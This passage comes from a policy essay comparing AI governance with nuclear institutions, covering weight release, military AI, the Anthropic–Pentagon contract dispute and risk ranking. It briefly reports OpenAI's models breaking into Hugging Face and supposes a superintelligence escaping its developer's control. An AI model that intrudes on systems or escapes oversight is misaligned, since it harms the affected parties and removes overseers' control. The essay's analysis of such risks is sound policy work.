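This objection counts against both the ranking and the institutions. Two dangers are hard to rank if experts can't agree on how one of them would happen, and an inspectorate needs member states that believe in the threat. However, a lack of evidence only makes AI's place in the ranking uncertain; it doesn't show that it is low.

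Nuclear history is also less tidy than Afina and Lewis suggest. Scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the early 1980s, well over a decade after the NPT opened for signature, so governments set up the main nuclear institutions without knowing about what may be the largest danger. Its size is still in dispute. Afina and Lewis cite calculations that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation. Xia and colleagues' much less extreme 2022 study estimates that a war with 100 weapons of about the Hiroshima bomb's power would kill 27 million people directly and leave about 255 million without food two years later.

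States could act without settling such questions because it was enough to agree that one bomb could destroy a city. Governments might similarly agree that a model should not help people make biological weapons, even if they never agreed about extinction.

People can also be slow to agree on what the evidence shows. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda gives the example of the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949. American aircraft detected radioactive particles from the test, but analysts disagreed about whether they came from a weapon or some other man-made incident, and well after 1949 President Truman still seems to have doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Panda thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and may instead spread gradually, as electricity and aviation did.

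Stewart's point about states has held up well so far. In September 2026, the United States rejected the 20-country call for oversight, even though OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

### Releasing a model to the public

Nobody sells nuclear weapons to the public. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article in which Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful capability that people can use and improve. An AI company may give a new model to millions of people at once, and some of them will find uses that the company never tested.

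When customers use a model on the company's own computers, the company can watch for misuse and withdraw the model, but it can do neither once it publishes the weights. By contrast, Klyman and Piliero point out that people tend to notice when somebody moves nuclear assets.

The closest nuclear counterpart to releasing model weights is probably Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953. Through this programme, the United States shared reactor technology and trained foreign scientists. India later made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. But each country still needed a physical reactor, and the suppliers knew where it was. A user can copy released model weights for almost nothing, without the developer knowing.

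The public release of AI systems is mainly a reason not to copy nuclear institutions. The IAEA deals with governments and the sites they declare, and has no way to supervise millions of users. For ranking the risks, public release matters because it makes harm more likely to come from misuse by many people than from one leader's decision, though the total harm would not necessarily be smaller.

### A new Manhattan Project

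Some American officials compare AI with the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In 2024 a congressional commission on China urged the government to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to win the race to advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called that race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons, who gives both examples, argues in the title of the piece that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course.

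The White House has also compared its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, to the Manhattan Project. The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison in *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), Caixin's Chinese version of a *Financial Times* column. He thinks it is meant to sound both urgent and reassuring, and that it makes the present danger look cleaner than it is. Advanced AI came from private companies and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising.

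Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in February 2026 made a similar criticism, that the US government can't manage the risks of AI through secrecy or direct control because it is not the main builder. According to the meeting's report, the Manhattan Project cost less than $50 billion, while current investment in AI data centres is more than $400 billion. In the 1940s the government paid for the work, chose the goal and could have stopped it, but no one has that much control over AI.

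Talk of a Manhattan Project also encourages a race, because it implies an enemy who might finish first. Gibbons wants to give the government more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which is the opposite of what the commission recommended. The companies were competing before officials adopted the phrase, so its effect is hard to judge, but it could still make a race look like the responsible choice.

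The actual Manhattan Project is a poor argument for racing. It began largely from fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 American intelligence had captured documents showing that Germany was nowhere near one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he learned that the Germans had given up, though almost everyone else stayed.

This is an objection to copying the Manhattan Project. It is compatible with ranking advanced AI alongside nuclear weapons, since someone who thought superintelligence was as dangerous as the bomb would have a good reason to oppose a crash programme to build it. It also leaves open whether governments should copy the nuclear inspectorates and regulators that came later.

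### Presidents and company heads

Gibbons finds one part of the comparison helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, an arrangement known as sole authority. The heads of frontier AI companies, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, also make decisions that could harm millions of people. The harm would come later and less directly than from a missile, when other people used a released model maliciously.

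Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. A company head's power is less absolute, because boards, investors and courts can restrain it. But unlike the president, the head of OpenAI isn't chosen by voters.

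The case for sharing power is stronger in AI because there is more time to decide. The usual defence of sole launch authority is that a president might have only minutes to respond to an attack. A company can almost always wait a few weeks before releasing a model, so the delay from requiring a second, independent approval would matter much less. This difference doesn't affect the ranking either, but it is a reason not to copy the American system of launch authority, which AI companies already partly resemble.

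### Hatz's reply to the critics

Hatz thinks that many critics point to differences between AI and nuclear technology as if researchers compared the two only to find a policy to copy. In the 43 works that Hatz reviewed, researchers also use the comparison as a source of concepts, warnings and bolder options, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely similar.

MAIM is Hatz's main example of a borrowed concept. Comparing it with mutual assured destruction helps show what AI deterrence would lack.

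The Manhattan Project's secrecy offers a warning, and a difference between the technologies makes the lesson more useful. Ord (2022) describes how Soviet spies got past the project's security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not delay safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, assuming secrecy will preserve their lead. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.

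Even with stolen plans for the bomb, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build a reactor and make plutonium, and historians usually estimate that spying saved it only a year or two. Somebody who stole a model's weights would have the finished product and would need only enough chips to run it, far fewer than it took to train. Nuclear secrecy failed even though theft was worth relatively little. In AI, one successful theft could wipe out a developer's whole lead, so there is even less reason to count on having time for safety work at the end.

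The lesson of nuclear restraint does not apply to AI. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars think each year without nuclear use strengthens the expectation that nobody will break the pattern. This works because everyone would know if a state did. AI has no comparable record of non-use, because people use it constantly. Governments could still forbid a particular use, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, but they would need other reasons to expect the ban to last.

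Hatz would count even this as a gain, since learning that a nuclear policy won't work for AI is "itself an important lesson". But no comparison could fail if its similarities count as models and its differences as warnings. A fairer test is whether we learn something from the nuclear case that would be hard to learn from AI alone. The history of secrecy passes this test because it shows how a well-guarded project leaked, but the history of non-use doesn't, because anyone who knows how widely people use AI can already see why it doesn't carry over.

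The comparison's third function, supporting bolder options, can also help the critics' opponents. In 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy. Hatz argues that such precedents make equally ambitious proposals for AI respectable, such as an international monopoly over compute. But the commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project also used nuclear history to make a drastic proposal look reasonable.

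Panda's own work supports the more modest part of Hatz's reply. Panda is one of the analogy's best-known critics, but *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear verification for advice about AI, such as settling definitions carefully and doing the technical work before an agreement looks politically possible.

### What the critics would use instead

Afina and Lewis prefer models from other fields, as do Kahn and Horowitz. Both pairs suggest the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The table also includes the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which Kahn and Horowitz suggest, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Afina and Lewis suggest.

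| Model | What it does now | What an AI version could do |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Reviews trial results before a medicine goes on sale | Require audits and risk assessments, and widen a release in stages |
| ICAO | Sets aviation safety standards that national regulators apply | Set common safety standards for national AI regulators |
| ITU | Sets technical standards and regularly updates the rules for radio | Update technical rules as AI changes |
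| IPCC | Assesses climate research for governments | Give governments a shared account of the evidence |

The FDA is closer to a nuclear power regulator than to the IAEA, because companies need its approval before selling a product. The critics are therefore mainly rejecting the comparison with weapons and non-proliferation, and could accept much of the case for licensing. But the FDA relies on being able to withdraw a medicine if new dangers appear. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so an AI regulator would have to be more cautious before release.

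The IPCC model addresses Stewart's concern that states need to agree on the threat before they act. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. But the climate example is only partly encouraging, because global emissions have risen a great deal since governments founded the IPCC in 1988.

Other critics would begin with smaller steps. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is both more urgent and harder than building international frameworks. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments and companies start with narrow agreements and voluntary limits on especially dangerous uses. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also finds traditional arms control unsuitable, but its proposals include an "AI cartel" to distinguish military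 from civilian applications.

Kahn and Horowitz would rely mostly on institutions that already oversee the areas where people use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. This approach suits many present harms. A health regulator, for example, could have checked the American hospital program that gave Black patients lower scores. It is less clear which existing institution would be responsible for a general model that is still in development. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was not being used for lending, medical care or military work.

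## Whether AI can be divided into civilian and military kinds

A government that wants stricter rules for military AI than for civilian AI needs a way to tell them apart. Nuclear inspectors can use physical evidence to distinguish military from civilian uses of nuclear technology, although that evidence is less clear than people often suppose.

### How firm the nuclear line is

The material, the facilities and a state's declared purpose mark the line between civilian and military nuclear technology, but none of the three is enough alone to draw it. Inspectors can weigh and sample uranium, and they can recognise a plant that separates plutonium. By a common estimate, however, enriching uranium to reactor grade takes about 70 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a large civilian enrichment programme, such as Iran's, can alarm other governments before it has made any bomb material.

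Declared purpose is the weakest of the three, as India showed. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. There were no international inspections, because the IAEA did not yet exist. India later separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and on 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert.

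The Indian government called its 1974 nuclear test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". American and Soviet engineers had tried using nuclear explosions for excavation and gas production, so the phrase was not absurd at the time. But Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned India in 1971 that Canada would not accept any nuclear explosion as a peaceful use. The drafters of the NPT, which India had not joined, had taken the same view. They barred members without nuclear weapons from making any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose, because a device made for excavation could also be used as a weapon.

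Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975, and this group grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the export rules it published in 1978, a buyer had to promise not to use its imports in any nuclear explosive and had to accept IAEA safeguards on them. In 1992 the members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities, with an exception for the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises.

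The Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India in 2008, after India had agreed to separate its civilian and military programmes. India put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, on the civilian side and opened them to inspection. The other eight also make electricity, and some have much the same design as the 14. Only an agreement separates them, but inspectors can at least count the reactors and check the fuel in those on the civilian side.

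### One set of weights for two kinds of work

AI has no equivalent of an enrichment level that inspectors could measure. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small general model whose weights anyone can download. The company EdgeRunner AI then trained it further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) compares the retrained model with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on questions about ground combat, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The small model did as well or better in nearly every comparison.

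The military version also did about as well as the original gpt-oss-20b on general tests of science, reasoning and following instructions. The only significant loss was on school mathematics, at one of the model's settings. The same weights could therefore help both an army medic and an insurance clerk. EdgeRunner AI wrote the military tests itself, and they measure question answering rather than combat performance, but the result shows that military training need not make a general model less useful to civilians. By contrast, ordinary power reactors can't use weapons-grade uranium unless someone dilutes it first.

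Armed forces in rival countries can also start from the same model. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list Defense Llama, an American system for command and targeting, and ChatBIT, a Chinese one. Both are built on Llama, a family of models that Meta released to the public.

The US military wants its models to be close to the commercial ones. In an AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, aimed to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. One of its projects, GenAI.mil, would give such models to three million civilian and military staff. Another would develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", meaning everything up to the attack itself.

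OpenAI put a version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. A company official suggested using it to draft transport requirements and reconcile supply records, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat. Someone who examined only a model's weights would be unlikely to discover this decision about where and how people use it.

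### Telling the two apart from outside

In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Alan Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, examines this problem from a rival government's point of view. Hickey uses "distinguishability" to mean how easily other states can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. The idea comes from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who pair it with integration, meaning how deeply both sectors rely on the technology. If both rely on it heavily, an inspector who checks civilian uses may also see military secrets. States therefore find a technology hardest to monitor when it is deeply integrated and its uses look alike, and Hickey thinks this describes general AI models fairly well.

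Hickey's main historical example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both governments agreed that these missiles were destabilising, and each was confident it could recognise the other's. Inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched the missiles being destroyed. The ban also covered missiles with conventional warheads, so nobody had to work out whether a particular missile was nuclear.

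An AI agreement would need similarly recognisable features. Hickey rates the parts of an AI system roughly as follows:

| Part of the system | How easily outsiders can tell its purpose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very hard | Developers keep the details secret, and the methods suit any purpose |
| Training data | Hard | Most of it is general |
| Chips | Hard to moderately hard | They are traceable, but they also have many civilian uses |
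| Trained model | Harder as models improve | A more general model has more uses of both kinds |
| Software around the model | Moderately hard | It may be specialised, but people can change it quickly |
| Weapons and other hardware | Easy | A missile has few other uses |

The dataset that developers use to adapt a finished model could help inspectors tell military AI from civilian AI. It is smaller and more specific than the original training data, so it reveals more about the developers' aims. For example, EdgeRunner AI's 1.6 million military records would be a strong clue, if an inspector could see them.

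Where a system runs can also help distinguish military from civilian AI. A drone may need a small model on its own chip because it can't wait for a response from a distant data centre, while an office assistant can run in the cloud. Location is much less useful for identifying military planning and weapons research, which can use the same data centres as civilian work.

A connection to a weapon is the clearest sign that an AI system is military. Hickey therefore thinks limits on weapons platforms are more practical than limits on models. But even weapons can be ambiguous. Hickey notes that in 2009 Vladimir Putin approved of an American plan to use the Aegis missile defence system, which was poorly suited to stopping Russian missiles. Russia later complained that the launchers of a land-based version in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty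 collapsed in 2019 after a dispute over the range of a Russian missile.

Hickey also proposes a rough measure of how much civilian progress helps armed forces. If civilian abilities improve by *x* per cent and military abilities improve by *y* per cent as a result, the conversion rate is *y*/*x*. A rate near 1 would mean a rival could treat almost any civilian advance as a military one. In July 2024 Hickey thought the rate was low because models were too unreliable for many military tasks and armed forces needed time to test them. The Department of War's 30-day target is meant to shorten that delay, so the rate has probably risen, although nobody has measured it.

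Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for military systems that meet two conditions, regardless of who built the underlying model or why. The system must depend on modern AI methods that bring risks of their own, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings, and it must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if only by giving advice.

This works well for a drone that picks its own targets, and it leaves out software that schedules army trucks. Whether it covers the chatbot in the Chinese ship incident is less clear. The analyst asked about a cargo list, not for advice on using force, but the answer nearly led to an armed boarding. A rule covering every system whose output might eventually influence an attack would include most of the software at a military headquarters.

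### How the law divides them

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law that ranks AI by risk. Hatz notes that it draws on product-safety law, unlike the many proposals that borrow from nuclear governance. The Act mostly sorts systems by what people use them for:

- A few uses are illegal, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unfairly because of the score.
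- High-risk uses include choosing job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. Developers have to meet standards for data, record-keeping and human oversight.
- Some systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI.
- Most other systems, such as spam filters, have few or no new obligations.

The Dutch program that picked out parents for benefit checks would probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. But the Act does not apply to programs used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, however dangerous they are. This exclusion reflects the EU's treaties, which leave national security to member states, and does not mean that European legislators thought military AI was safer.

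The Act's military exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a company that sells one system to both hospitals and armies has to comply with the Act, as does anyone who uses a military system for policing or disaster relief. With live facial recognition, much can depend on the user. Police may use it in public places only in a few serious situations, such as a search for a kidnapping victim, but the Act places no limits on an army that uses the same software for a purely military purpose.

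Sorting AI models by use is difficult when a single model can serve many purposes. The EU's AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, with the strictest for those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. European legislators thus judged the danger of the most capable models partly by the size of the training run instead of by the customer.

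The nuclear system has a similar gap, since IAEA inspectors do not monitor the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. But the NPT prohibits all its other members from having nuclear weapons, and no treaty prohibits countries from having military AI.

The laws of war still apply to an army that uses AI, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Most of the rules written for military AI are voluntary. More than 50 states have endorsed a 2023 American political declaration on its responsible use. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 and another on military AI by 159 to 2, but neither is binding. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles, and the United States and China did not sign.

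### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because there is so little binding law, a developer's contract may set the most specific limits on how an army uses a model. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes Anthropic's first terms for government customers, which let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis but kept the company's general ban on designing or using weapons. By January 2026, the terms for military customers also allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

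In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for the same freedom, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. In the January strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all AI contracts within 180 days and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

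In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be vital for national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, a problem that better technology would make worse.

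The government mainly argued that military decisions were its to make, not its suppliers'. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Three days later, President Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and his appointees. Amodei had already accepted that the military makes military decisions, but argued that a company may still decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

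On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on American systems. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter arrived on 4 March and affected only work done directly under Pentagon contracts.

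The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the Pentagon made under two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not yet decided whether to do so by 20 November (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

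Anthropic accepted military uses of its AI for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. It refused one other military use and one use that would mostly affect civilians at home, so neither limit matches the division between civilian and military uses. The Pentagon did not want any limits on lawful use.

The California court also found that Anthropic could not enforce its limits. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Its software gives each request a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic might therefore never have found out if the Pentagon had broken its contract. Canada had also relied on a customer's promise when it supplied India's reactor, but India's test became public within hours.

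The Pentagon, for its part, feared that a future version of Claude might contain hidden limits, which it could not easily have found by examining the weights. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any comparable AI model.

### Purpose, size and cause in four AI hazards

In nuclear technology, purpose, size of harm and cause of harm roughly correspond. The table classifies four AI hazards in the same three ways.

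| Hazard | Purpose of the system | Possible size of the harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital program underestimates how ill Black patients are | Civilian | Worse care for many patients | Faulty design |
| A chatbot's false intelligence report leads to an attack | Military | From a skirmish to a nuclear war | Mistake |
| A terrorist uses a public model to help make a biological weapon | Civilian | From a failed plot to a pandemic | Deliberate misuse |
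| A superintelligence escapes its developer's control | Civilian or military | Up to human extinction | Unintended by its developer |

The three divisions sort the four cases differently. Only the hospital program resembles a nuclear power station in all three respects, and none of the four closely resembles a nuclear weapon. The false report comes from a military system but is caused by a mistake, while the biological weapon involves a civilian product and a deliberate attack. The superintelligence's purpose is almost no guide to the harm, which could be the same whether a company built it to sell or an army built it to win wars.

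Some AI hazards fit the nuclear pattern. If a government sent thousands of armed drones to kill the people of a city, the purpose would be military and the harm would be large and deliberate. Four examples are too few to establish how common such cases are, but they are enough to show that a regulator can't rely on purpose alone.

Three of the four harms in the table are hypothetical, but recorded cases also show that a system's purpose does not determine the cause of a harm. In the war with Iran, the American military's targeting system missed a note that one target was a school. The cause was an oversight, even though the system was military.

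Safeguards that AI companies already use also do not always follow the division between civilian and military uses. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped arrange suitable access. The agency's work is civilian, but questions about dangerous diseases can look much the same whether they come from a doctor or a terrorist. A developer that filters such questions has to consider what the answers would let somebody do, and has to know who is asking if it wants to make exceptions.

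A ban on weapons that fire without human approval could help with the drones, but it wouldn't address any of the hazards in the table. The hospital needed a better measure of illness than cost, and the analyst's commanders needed someone to check the original evidence. Keeping a public model from helping a terrorist depends on what the model can do and who can use it. The danger from a superintelligence depends mainly on whether its developer can control it, and the customer's identity doesn't affect that.

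## Whether AI risks can be measured and ranked as nuclear risks are

If purpose is a poor guide to the danger of an AI system, regulators could try to rank systems by how much harm they might do and how likely that harm is. Nuclear engineers do this for power stations with some success. Nobody has managed it for nuclear war, and the worst harms people fear from AI are hard to measure for some of the same reasons.

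### How engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown

A probabilistic risk assessment starts with something that could go wrong and follows each way it could develop. Suppose a reactor loses power from the electricity grid once in 20 years on average. It still needs power to pump cooling water, so two diesel generators should start. Each of them fails once in 50 attempts. If both fail, batteries keep some equipment going for a few hours, and nine times out of ten the staff restore power before the batteries run out. With these made-up figures, a small event tree has three paths:

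| What happens after grid power fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 1/20 × 2,499/2,500 | About 1 in 20 | Safe |
| Both generators fail, but staff restore power in time | 1/20 × 1/2,500 × 9/10 | About 1 in 56,000 | Safe |
| Both generators fail, and staff are too late | 1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/10 | 1 in 500,000 | Core damage |

Engineers do the same for burst pipes, fires and other starting events, then add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in a damaged core. The total is the core damage frequency, and the NRC's target is no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

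The multiplication in the table works only if the generators fail independently. If a shared fault, such as dirty fuel, raised the chance of losing both from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 200, core damage would be about 12 times as likely. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded nearly all the generators at Japan's Fukushima plant at once, and three reactor cores melted.

Estimates of this kind can be badly wrong, but engineers can compare them with experience. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, and five cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one for every 4,000 years of operation. This record is a reason to distrust very small estimates, though it is not a fair test of the NRC's target because Chernobyl's design would not have got an American licence. In 1978, a panel that reviewed the American reactor study of 1975 concluded that the study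 had greatly understated its uncertainty.

### The seven-level event scale

After a nuclear incident or accident, governments rate its severity on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | A plant breaks its operating limits |
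| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979; Windscale, England, 1957 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |

The rating depends on how much radiation people received, how much damage there was inside the plant and how many safety measures failed. A near miss can therefore get a rating even if nobody was hurt. At Forsmark a shared electrical fault, much like the one in the example above, stopped two of the four emergency generators from supplying power, but the other two worked.

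The scale covers accidents but not deliberate attacks, so Hiroshima has no rating. It does cover accidents at military plants. Two of the worst nuclear accidents, the explosion of a waste tank near Kyshtym and the reactor fire at Windscale, happened at plants that made plutonium for bombs. They are another exception to the rule that military nuclear harm is deliberate.

### Deaths on record and deaths that could happen

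Death tolls offer a way to compare accidents with attacks, although the estimates vary widely.

| Event | Estimated deaths | What the estimates cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 70,000 to 140,000 | Deaths by the end of 1945 |
| Nagasaki, 1945 | 40,000 to 70,000 | Deaths by the end of 1945 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within months; most later estimates run from 4,000 to 60,000 | Mostly future cancers, over different areas |
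| Fukushima, 2011 | About 2,300 linked to the disaster's aftermath, mainly evacuation; 0 to 1,300 from radiation | Official records for the first figure, calculations for the second |
| A full-scale war between the United States and Russia | More than 5 billion | Xia and colleagues' model, including famine |

The estimates of Chernobyl deaths differ so much because nearly all the deaths are calculated rather than counted. The lowest long-term figure, 4,000, covers the 600,000 people who received the most radiation. About a quarter of them would die of cancer anyway, so the accident would raise their cancer deaths from about 150,000 to 154,000, an increase that is very hard to detect. The higher figures include much of Europe, where hundreds of millions of people each faced a tiny extra risk.

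Weapons rank above power stations in this table by both deaths so far and possible deaths, but the two rankings can differ. Someone who counted only deaths from accidents and attacks since 1946 would rank power stations as more dangerous, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since then. That count would exclude deaths from weapons tests. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated in 1991 that fallout from the tests would cause about 430,000 fatal cancers by 2000. For nuclear weapons, the ranking by possible deaths matters more, even though the 5 billion deaths are hypothetical.

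The chance of a nuclear war is much less certain than its effects. If something has not happened in *n* attempts, its rate is probably below 3/*n*. After 81 years without a nuclear attack, the annual chance is therefore probably below 3/81, or about 4 per cent, if it has been the same every year. There is no reason to think it has been, and the record is too short to distinguish an annual chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. Afina and Lewis call the nuclear risk quantifiable, which is true of a bomb's effects but not of the chance that someone will use one.

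### Expected deaths, and why experts' disagreements matter so much

A hazard's expected deaths are the chance that it occurs multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose one hazard kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing a billion people. Both have 1,000 expected deaths a year. After 80 years, the first would have killed 80,000 people and the second would almost certainly have killed nobody, so anyone who ranked them by recorded deaths would ignore the second.

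This works well if people agree on the chance. But suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of the billion deaths at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100 million.

| Yearly chance of a billion deaths | Expected deaths per year | Yearly risk to one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 1 in 800 million |
| Average of the two | 500,005 | 1 in 16,000 |

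The average is almost exactly half the higher estimate, and the lower one contributes five deaths to it. If the second expert decided that the disaster was impossible, the average would fall only to 500,000. To bring the expected deaths back down to 1,000, a government would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure that the second expert was right, which is a lot of confidence to have in any expert on an event that has never happened.

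The choice of average matters too. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Here it gives a chance of about 1 in 316,000, or roughly 3,200 expected deaths, less than a hundredth of the ordinary average. The ordinary average makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are making rough guesses at the same number and are equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor. It is rarely clear which of these situations applies.

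Expected deaths are also an incomplete measure of risk. A billion deaths at once, which could destroy a civilisation, count the same as a billion deaths spread over a million years. The measure excludes the future generations who would never exist after an extinction, and it doesn't account for whether the people at risk agreed to it or gain anything from it. It also counts harms that kill nobody as zero, including most of what happened to the Dutch parents falsely accused of fraud.

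Nuclear engineers faced some of these questions early on. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) revisits the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr distinguished individual risk, now usually measured as the yearly chance that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. In the example, the steady and rare hazards pose the same individual risk, about 1 in 8 million a year, but only the rare one poses a large societal risk.

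For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 1 death a year per 10,000 people, about the same as the risks people accept in everyday life. The design target was far lower, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. The first expert's estimate of 1 in 8,000 is above Starr's upper limit, while the second expert's estimate of 1 in 800 million is below the design target. A regulator using these limits would have to ban the technology if the first expert was right, but could largely ignore the danger if the second was.

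### Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe

Real estimates for AI are nearly as far apart. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A separate group was asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The wording of the question seems to have affected the answers as much as any knowledge of the risk did.

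A forecasting tournament in 2022 is more useful here because it also asked about nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years. They spent months discussing the risks, and the organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These are the median estimates for the period up to 2100, with specialists answering for their own field:

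| Group and outcome | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.1% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.07% |
| Specialists, catastrophe | 12% | 8% |
| Specialists, extinction | 3% | 0.55% |

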